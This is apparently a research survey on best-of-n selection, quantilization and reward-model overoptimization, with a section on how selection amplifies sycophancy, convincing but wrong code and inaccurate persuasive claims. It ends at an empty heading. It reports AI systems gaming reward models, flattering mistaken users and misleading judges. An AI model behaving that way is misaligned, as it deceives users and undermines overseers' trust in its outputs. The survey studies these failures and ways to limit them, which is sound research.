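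Quantilization resembles training with a KL penalty, since both can be seen as conditioning the base policy on the score. A quantilizer samples from the base policy conditioned on a score in the top fraction q. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ is the base policy exponentially tilted by the score divided by λ, which treats the score as soft evidence. In a discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one participant doubted that people will ever give good feedback on whether a model tells the truth, and for that reason saw staying close to existing data as important protection.

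The penalty caps the policy's density ratio only if approval has a maximum. If approval runs from 0 to 1, the ratio cannot exceed e^(1/λ), which is 16 for λ = 0.36 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. The penalty may also fail in training. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all, so they used a fixed budget instead.

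*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers usually measure KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model, but sometimes from an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. In that case, the KL penalty limits only the drift since that checkpoint. Lambert adds in *Lecture 10* that best practice for the penalty also differs when training uses verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of an answer.

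Whether anyone knows how to train a quantilizer depends partly on the definition. If any limit on divergence from the base policy is enough, developers have trained quantilizers for years. If a quantilizer must respect the 1/q cap, which Carey's trained quantilizers could break, the participant in Forethought's discussion who called training one an open problem has the better case. Everitt and colleagues define a general agent that would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy before choosing one, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

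## Measured quality as the number of candidates grows

The limits derived so far hold for any rater, so a developer cannot use them to determine whether selecting with a particular rater improves the outputs. Researchers test this by selecting outputs with one score, measuring their quality in some other way, and repeating with more candidates. In the earliest experiments, people judged quality. Most later experiments used a larger model instead, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

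### Summaries and web answers judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to compare it with a summary written by a person. They tried several scores, including reward models and ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked with fewer candidates under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from a model trained only on examples, but on about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

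In a well-known graph from the same paper, human preference rises, then falls until the reward model's scores correlate negatively with what people want. That graph shows reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model, not best-of-n.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 on a model that searches the web and writes answers with references. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons selected the answers. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. By the reward model's own ranking, the best of 64 beats a fresh draw 98.5% of the time (64/65), so most of the apparent advantage did not appear in human preferences. The gap comes partly from the reward model's error and partly from noise in the human judgements.

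Nakano and colleagues reported no decline in measured quality up to 64 candidates. They suggested that their reward model may have performed well because its training data came mainly from unselected and best-of-n answers, the same kinds of answers it later ranked. They also trained a second reward model on separate data, and its scores predicted people's preferences among the best-of-n answers well, so it was reasonable to use a model to measure quality in larger experiments.

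### A larger reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. A small model picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer. Because no people took part, the researchers could test up to 60,000 candidates.

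The average gold score rose at first and later fell. With the base policy's average set to zero, they described it with the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α gives the benefit of the first bit of selection, and β determines how quickly the benefit wears off. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the predictions were accurate.

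The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. The peak gain is therefore α²/4β, at a KL divergence of α²/4β². One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table shows the gain as a share of its peak, for curves that peak at three different values of n.

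| Candidates (n) | Peak at 16 | Peak at 64 | Peak at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 87% | 100% |
| 60,000 | −78% | 40% | 91% |

Near the peak, the exact number of candidates matters little for average quality. If quality peaks at 16 candidates, best-of-64 still keeps 90% of the peak gain, and the gain disappears only at about 4,200. The number matters more for the risk from a rare exploit, which can grow in proportion to n throughout this range.

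Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to strong selection picking answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps. Ordinary noise does not explain the fall, because with independent bell-curve errors the winning answer would keep improving as n grows.

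Larger reward models did better, and β fell steadily as they grew. For a given α, a smaller β moves the peak to a larger n and makes it higher. More training data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

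The gold model is a fallible rater. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model picked the usual answer, "A sponge", from 10 candidates, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 candidates, the small model picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. An experiment with a gold model measures how well a small model imitates a larger one. It does not detect errors that both models share, or errors in the human judgements used to train the larger model.

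### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, selected candidates with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested up to 8,192 candidates on each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached at any n.

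The peak gain grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because the plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, although the square root fitted better for the larger two. The pattern held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's true preference.

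A simplified model shows why the amount of comparison data limits the gain from selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If the quality of each answer is independent of the others, the comparisons give no information about answers outside that set. Let p be the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At most, the developer can identify the best of about 2pM known answers, so the average gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of quality. This is nearly the same as the earlier limit σ√(2 ln n), with the number of relevant compared answers in place of n. Drawing more candidates than that adds nothing the reward model can use. Real reward models generalize to answers outside their training data, so this bound is not an exact cap for them, but Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the training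 data.

### Human feedback and two simulations of it

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment with human feedback and with two kinds of simulated feedback. The base policy was LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they had trained to follow instructions. In each version, raters compared 10,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons. Raters of the same kind then judged the selected answers against those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

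Some raters were more consistent than others. The table's middle column shows how often one verdict went against the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of feedback | Verdicts against the majority | Win rate as selection grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Rose, then fell |
| 13 model raters, with a quarter of the training labels flipped | 43% | Rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | Kept rising |

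They found that best-of-n worked best with about 16 candidates, far fewer than their default of 1,024. But with GPT-4's feedback, best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, a ranking that human feedback contradicted. Anyone relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that much stronger selection was safe.

GPT-4's accuracy did not predict this. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The difference was in consistency. When Dubois and colleagues added random label flips to GPT-4's feedback, overoptimization appeared, and when they removed the flips from the 13 model raters, it disappeared. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that made quality start to fall, while 17.5% did not.

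Random noise in the labels has this effect because a reward model learns from a limited number of them, and whatever it wrongly learns is then fixed. Although the noise itself favours no kind of answer, the trained model overrates the same kind every time. The noise therefore becomes a steady bias in the score, and a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include an answer the model overrates.

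The rising GPT-4 curve partly reflects real improvement. Dubois and colleagues trained one model by reinforcement learning on GPT-4's feedback and another on the noisy simulation, then had people judge both. The first won 50% of comparisons and the second 43%, while the untrained base policy won 44%. Consistent labels seem to produce a better reward model, even by human standards, but they are a poor guide to how much selection a reward model trained on human labels can withstand.

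The size of the gain measured by human judges is uncertain. AlpacaFarm reports that best-of-n raised the human win rate from 44% to about 51%, but that result is labeled best-of-1,024 in one table and best-of-16 in another. If 1,024 is correct, quality was still above the base policy's at that number of candidates, well past the peak. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly two points, and the judges were 16 crowdworkers whom the researchers had picked for agreeing with them.

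### Using the lowest of several scores

If a reward model's mistakes come partly from chance in its training, a second model trained with different random choices should make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They selected from up to 12,500 candidates and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They did this with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped.

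They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus half the variance, which penalizes disagreement. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from all five models, and an exploit gets 0.3 from four of them and 5 from the fifth. The exploit wins on the average, 1.24 to 0.8, but loses on the lowest score, 0.3 to 0.8, and on the penalized average, −0.53 to 0.8.

Selecting by the lowest score or the penalized average showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise, but selecting by the plain average did when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 candidates, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% better than a single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy ones.

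This is strong evidence that a cautious ensemble removes errors that differ from one reward model to the next. It provides little evidence about biases in the labels, which all five models would learn. This experiment could not detect such a bias, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality.

### When quality rises, levels off or falls

Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, attribute the different outcomes to which answers get the very highest scores. More candidates help if most of those answers are correct, but eventually do harm if most are incorrect, even when correct answers score higher on average. There is also a critical case between these two, in which neither correct nor incorrect answers come to dominate the top scores.

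Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the rater scores the correct one higher 67% of the time, about the rate at which people agree with one another in AlpacaFarm. An answer with a score of 2 is correct 67% of the time, but an answer with a score of 4 is correct only 14% of the time. The winner's median score is 2 with four candidates and about 4 with 64, so adding candidates moves selection from scores where the rater is useful to scores where the same rater is misleading.

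Measured quality can also level off because many outputs share the top score. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the base policy's outputs get full marks, a pool of 44 candidates contains at least one such output 99% of the time, so drawing more candidates barely raises measured quality.

Recent experiments include all three patterns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had model raters pick answers to medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model graded the choices. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested how well a model that reads both images and text selects generated images. Across all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 candidates. On the hard prompts, it rose until about 120 candidates and then stayed flat to 128,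 which is too short a stretch to show a plateau. On prompts with new kinds of objects, it peaked at 20 candidates and was 0.6 points lower at 32, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

| Experiment | Most candidates | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | 64 | People's preferences | No decline reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, medicine and science | 40 | Grades from a stronger model | Rose |
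| Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 feedback | 1,024 | GPT-4's preferences | Rose |
| Coste and colleagues, lowest of five scores | 12,500 | Larger reward model | No fall |
| *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, hard prompts | 128 | Judged accuracy | Rose, then flat from about 120 |
| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | Larger reward model | Rose, then fell |
| Dubois and colleagues, human feedback | At least 128 | People's preferences | Rose, then fell, with the best n about 16 |

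A curve that rises up to 40 candidates may still turn down at 400, so the top rows do not show that those raters are safe at every n. In the two experiments judged by people, WebGPT's reward model had 175 billion parameters, while AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion and less training data. Gao and colleagues' findings about size and data may therefore explain why AlpacaFarm's quality peaked at about 16 candidates while WebGPT's showed no decline up to 64, although the tasks differed too. Both experiments used base policies far weaker than current models, and the newer curves are based mostly on model judgements.

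### Raters that look accurate but choose badly

Developers often check a model rater by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why this can mislead. In the study, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

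The gap arises because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores, and a rater that tracks them agrees more with those scores. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so that part of the agreement doesn't help it choose. Choosing by GPT-5's scores gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, against 25% for a random choice.

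Ties made this worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the rater scores all four the same, the expected quality of the choice is 0.74, no better than picking at random. Finer scores can help even when they are no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found in training experiments that ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

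Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of those pairs were easy because they set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, and direct comparison did not bring the same gain in every test with four answers. The reference scores were ratings stored with the data, not new human judgements. Landesberg's main test also kept n at four and drew on several models and instructions, so it shows how weak a rater can be at a small n but doesn't measure how quality changes as n grows.

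The model judges in *Time to REFLECT* were less accurate when they faced several flawed alternatives instead of one, and they also did badly at scoring. The benchmark's scoring test required a judge to give a verified piece of research a strictly higher score than a flawed copy. No judge reached 55% overall in any of the three categories of error. Some weak judges succeeded close to 0% of the time, which suggests that they gave most pairs equal scores, since random scores without ties would succeed half the time.

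The labels in that benchmark are more reliable than a model's opinion because the researchers inserted each flaw deliberately and two people checked it. But every extra candidate in the benchmark is flawed. In ordinary best-of-n, extra candidates also add good answers, so the average quality of a judge's choices can rise even as the judge becomes less likely to find the single best answer.

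## Flaws that stronger selection makes more common

Average quality can rise while a particular flaw spreads, because improvements elsewhere outweigh it. Whether a flaw spreads depends on how often the base policy produces it and on how the flawed outputs rank. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, combine the two conditions in one exact formula. If a share p of the base policy's outputs has the flaw, best-of-n changes that share by

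n·p(1−p)·(W₁ − W₀),

where W₁ is the average of uⁿ⁻¹ over the flawed outputs, W₀ is the same average over the others, and u is the score percentile.

The factor p(1−p) is zero if the base policy never produces the flaw or always does, because selection then can't change how often the flaw appears. The difference W₁ − W₀ is positive only if flawed outputs rank higher, and as n grows it depends increasingly on the very top of the ranking.

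The formula is easy to check for two candidates. A pool contains one flawed and one unflawed output with probability 2p(1−p), and only these mixed pools can change the share of flawed outputs. If the rater scores the flawed output higher with probability w, the change is 2p(1−p)(w − ½). For example, if 30% of answers flatter the user and a flattering answer outscores a plain one 60% of the time, best-of-2 raises the share of flattering answers to 34%.

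With more candidates, the result of an average comparison no longer settles the direction. The table works through four invented cases:

- **Mild preference:** 30% of outputs have the flaw, and each flawed candidate is twice as likely to win as each unflawed one.
- **A few excellent honest answers:** half of all outputs have the flaw and outscore ordinary honest answers, but 5% of outputs are honest answers that outscore everything else.
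- **A few polished flawed answers:** 8% of outputs have the flaw and score below every honest answer, and another 2% have it and score above every honest answer.
- **Rare exploit:** 0.1% of outputs have the flaw, and they outscore everything else.

| Share of selected outputs with the flaw | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | 30% | 37% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
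| A few excellent honest answers | 50% | 70% | 77% | 44% | 4% |
| A few polished flawed answers | 10% | 5% | 8% | 28% | 73% |
| Rare exploit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

In the third case, a developer who tested four candidates would conclude that selection reduces the flaw, even though selecting from sixteen nearly triples it. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect can also reverse direction in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where a few very high-scoring answers dominate as the penalty weakens.

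### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of how best-of-n affects sycophancy. The researchers drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured whether answers praised a text more when the user liked it, moved towards a user's wrong guess, or repeated a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

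The effects were mixed. Selection made answers less likely to follow a wrong guess or repeat a mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to fit its praise to the user's taste. Selection with the same reward model produced less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation being scored. The candidates therefore already included less sycophantic answers, some of which had scored too low to be selected without that request.

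In a harder test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used 4,096 candidate answers from it. Each prompt stated a misconception and asked for a comment. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model still selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal rater that always preferred a truthful answer would have done so about 25% of the time.

The ideal rater fails only when none of the base policy's 4,096 candidates corrects the user, which happened in about a quarter of these cases. In about half, at least one candidate corrected the user, but the reward model ranked an agreeing answer above it. These figures depend on Claude 2's labels of which answers were truthful.

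Shapira and colleagues offer a way to predict the prompts on which selection will help. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guessing that it does. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with a reward model. A prompt's tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the corrections, so a positive tilt means that the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

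The tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar across three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then ran best-of-n on answers from a different model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. An average over all prompts can hide this split. If selection improves answers on two thirds of prompts, total sycophancy may fall even though answers to the other third get worse. This could explain part of the earlier mixed result, but Sharma and colleagues did not divide their prompts by tilt.

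The tilt is an imperfect measure. Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded more encouraging. The tilt also averages raw scores, while best-of-n uses only ranks. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win nearly every comparison and still have the lower average score, if a few of them score extremely badly. Best-of-2 would then increase sycophancy despite the negative tilt. A more direct test for best-of-n is to count how often an agreeing answer outranks a correction, and then check which kind is at the top of the ranking.

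The preference for agreement probably starts with the people who supply the training comparisons. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief.

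The other condition for amplification is that the base policy gives sycophantic answers at all. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but every version with further training had it. A developer who runs best-of-n on a released assistant should therefore expect some candidate answers to have this flaw.

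Shapira and colleagues note that if a model is confident regardless of what the user believes, p(1−p) is close to zero and selection has little to amplify. But that confidence may not last once the user objects. In Yao and colleagues' study, when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers as often when they had been confident as when they had been unsure. A developer therefore needs to measure the flaw with the objection in the prompt.

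### Convincing errors in code

A rater without a reference answer can accept a wrong answer that looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested how selection affects such errors on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them. Hidden unit tests determined which programs were correct.

With one candidate per problem, 27% of programs passed the tests and the rater accepted about 47%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, 29% of the selected programs passed and the rater accepted about 88%, a gap of 58.8 points. At least 58.8% of the selected programs were therefore wrong but accepted. When Zhou generated new sets of programs, the gap averaged 54.7 points.

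Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem, and the rater accepts 20% of its wrong programs. Then 97% of pools of 16 programs contain at least one that the rater accepts. Because none of the programs is correct, selection only replaces errors that the rater would have caught with errors that it misses.

A rater cannot accept more than 100% of the selected answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed their accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 29% accuracy, the limit is 71 points, and the measured gap was 83% of that. If 95% of the selected answers were correct, the gap could be at most 5 points. Convincing errors are therefore mainly a danger on tasks near the edge of what the base policy can do. The limit doesn't account for how severe the errors are, so the remaining 5% could still do serious harm.

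Zhou also had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, some under both a strict and a more lenient instruction. A negative gap means the rater accepted fewer of the selected programs than were correct.

| Rater | Gap at n = 16, strict | Gap at n = 16, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | Not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
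| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

Changing only the instruction moved Llama from rejecting too much to accepting nearly everything. In a separate check of single programs, Llama accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under the strict instruction, but 97% of correct and 92% of wrong ones under the lenient one. It distinguished right from wrong poorly in both cases. An intermediate instruction might bring the gap to zero without making the rater better at choosing, so a developer should also check what share of correct answers and what share of wrong answers the rater accepts.

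Zhou's remedy is to have the rater commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. If the rater works independently and accepts only exact matches, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate on those problems.

In the best-of-16 test, this remedy reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 37.8 points to 22.7. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 58.8 points to 63.7. The remedy needs a rater that can solve the task, and it suits tasks with a definite answer. Zhou leaves extending it to open-ended writing for future work.

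Zhou's most striking figures come from a separate experiment in self-play training, where a model learned from its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. In a version with reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

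Other raters also missed the trained errors. Even when raters from three model families all had to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 65%. Coste and colleagues' result with the lowest of five scores does not apply to errors that all the raters miss.

The remedy worked well here because the rater could solve 93% of the problems. When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the rater still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer.

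### Persuasive replies

A flaw can become more common even if the score does not reward it directly, because it may accompany something the score does reward. In political conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, selecting replies for persuasion made open models' claims less accurate and added an average of 1.15 checkable claims per conversation.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a by-product of selecting for persuasion.

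The number of claims explains only part of the gain. Across different prompting strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. The reward model presumably also favoured features of the replies that the researchers did not count.

Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) point to the importance of length. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite debaters, and moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. These experiments did not test selection, but they suggest that a word limit on candidates would remove some of what raises a persuasion score.

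In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how selecting persuasive arguments affects the accuracy of human and model judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In one-sided advice, a model that had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers. GPT-4-Turbo selected the most persuasive of n arguments without seeing the story. The study used word limits because its model raters favoured longer arguments.

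When the judges were models, increasing n made one-sided advice more misleading but debate more informative. Advisers assigned the wrong answer gained more from selection than those assigned the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them poor at defending false answers, so selection could improve their deceptive arguments more. In debate, selection helped the side with the correct answer more, and each side could expose the other's weak claims.

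| Judges | No help | One-sided advice, n = 16 | Debate, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

One-sided advice still left people better informed than no advice. The human tests used arguments selected from 16, so they show that debate works better at that setting but don't show how people's accuracy changes with n. The comparison also depended on a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Without it, model judges were less accurate in both set-ups, because models defending a wrong answer could lie more easily.

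Selection for persuasion does not necessarily favour falsehood. In debate, it helped the truth because an opponent could reply and the judge could trust the marked quotations. A developer who uses best-of-n to improve a single adviser has neither protection by default.

### Flaws that need few candidates and flaws that need many

Selecting from only a handful of candidates can make common flaws more frequent, since even a small pool often contains one. Convincing code errors and inaccurate political claims increased with 12 to 16 candidates. Adding more candidates may then have little further effect, as in the table's first case. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill stopped improving after 16 candidates, but they also made the model's wording more random in the test with 32, which may have affected the result.

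Rarer exploits need many more candidates to dominate the selected answers. An exploit that wins whenever it appears makes up half of all selected answers at 69 candidates if its base rate is 1%, and at about 6,900 if its base rate is 0.01%. But best-of-16 can still make an exploit with either base rate almost 16 times as common, which is close to the maximum under the np bound.

Small tests will usually miss that increase. If the base policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 draws, 300 answers selected by best-of-16 will contain it about 0.5 times on average. The flaws measured so far are mostly common ones, partly because experiments of this size can detect few rare ones.

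A common flaw can also have a rare form that is much more convincing. To test how well raters resist sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took the highest-scoring of 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these answers to short corrections 95% of the time. It preferred them to corrections that explained the mistake 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People also usually chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A rater that handles ordinary sycophantic answers well at n = 4 may therefore fail on the more convincing ones found by searching thousands of candidates.

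## Choosing the cap

The best number of candidates depends on how much harm exploits do relative to the gain from ordinary selection. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve across the base policy's outputs, and that the rater's noise follows an independent bell curve with the same variance. Suppose also that the base policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, and that an exploit wins whenever it is among the candidates and lowers quality by L standard deviations.

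The noise makes the standard deviation of the scores √2 times that of quality, so the winner's average score is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. On average, half of that score comes from quality and the rest from noise, so the expected gain in quality is about 0.71 times the expected maximum. The expected loss from exploits is L(1−(1−p)ⁿ), with p = 1/10,000.

| Candidates (n) | Gain before exploits | Net quality, L = 100 | Net quality, L = 1,000 |
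|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.09 | −0.35 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.14 | −1.55 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.02 | −4.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −7.22 | −92.9 |

The best n is about 30 when L = 100 and 4 when L = 1,000. Each extra candidate adds about Lp to the expected loss, while the quality it adds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In this example the two balance when n is roughly 0.3/(Lp). The best cap depends only on the product Lp, so it is the same for an exploit that is ten times rarer but causes ten times the loss.

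A developer who is unsure of L should choose a small n. Choosing n = 30 when L turns out to be 1,000 is much worse than not selecting at all, while choosing n = 4 when 30 would have been best still gives a net quality of 0.69, compared with a possible 1.14. A quantilizer with the same limit on the density ratio does better in both cases, with a net quality of 1.27 at q = 1/30 for L = 100, and 0.50 at q = 1/4 for L = 1,000.

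### Calculating the best n from trusted scores

Developers have to estimate these curves. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues show how to calculate the best n from a sample of outputs that have both a rater's score and a trusted measure of quality. Let g(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile u. The average true quality under best-of-n is the integral of g(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

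Their main theorem says that this average has at most one turning point as n grows. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem requires two quantities to increase with u: the ratio of a stronger rule's density to a weaker rule's, and the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with selection strength. Best-of-n meets both conditions. For example, the density ratio of best-of-16 to best-of-4 is 4u¹², and the rate for best-of-n is 1/n + ln u.

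The theorem requires only that true quality is bounded, which is not enough. For example, if g(u) = u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, average quality rises until n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and then rises again. The proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if g changes direction at most once. Such a g crosses any quality level at most twice, and averaging it with the best-of-n densities as weights cannot add crossings. An average that changed direction twice would cross some level three times, so the average changes direction at most once. A single change of direction is plausible for a rater that is informative up to some percentile and misleading above it, but a developer should check this against the data.

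At the turning point, the derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. When n = 16, adding a candidate therefore shifts probability from outputs below the 94th percentile to outputs above it. At the best n, the shift from adding a candidate leaves average quality unchanged.

Khalaf and colleagues use an example in which quality is proportional to u¹²(1−u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. Average quality under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), which is highest at n = √156, or about 12.5. If the best possible output is worth 1, average quality is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

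The HedgeTune algorithm solves the equation from data. It converts the rater's scores to percentiles, replaces the integral with a sum over the sample, searches for the n at which the sum is zero and rounds it to a whole number. The developer has to do this only once for a given rater and base policy. The equation also holds at a local minimum of quality, so it is worth checking that quality is higher at the chosen n than at neighbouring values.

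### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

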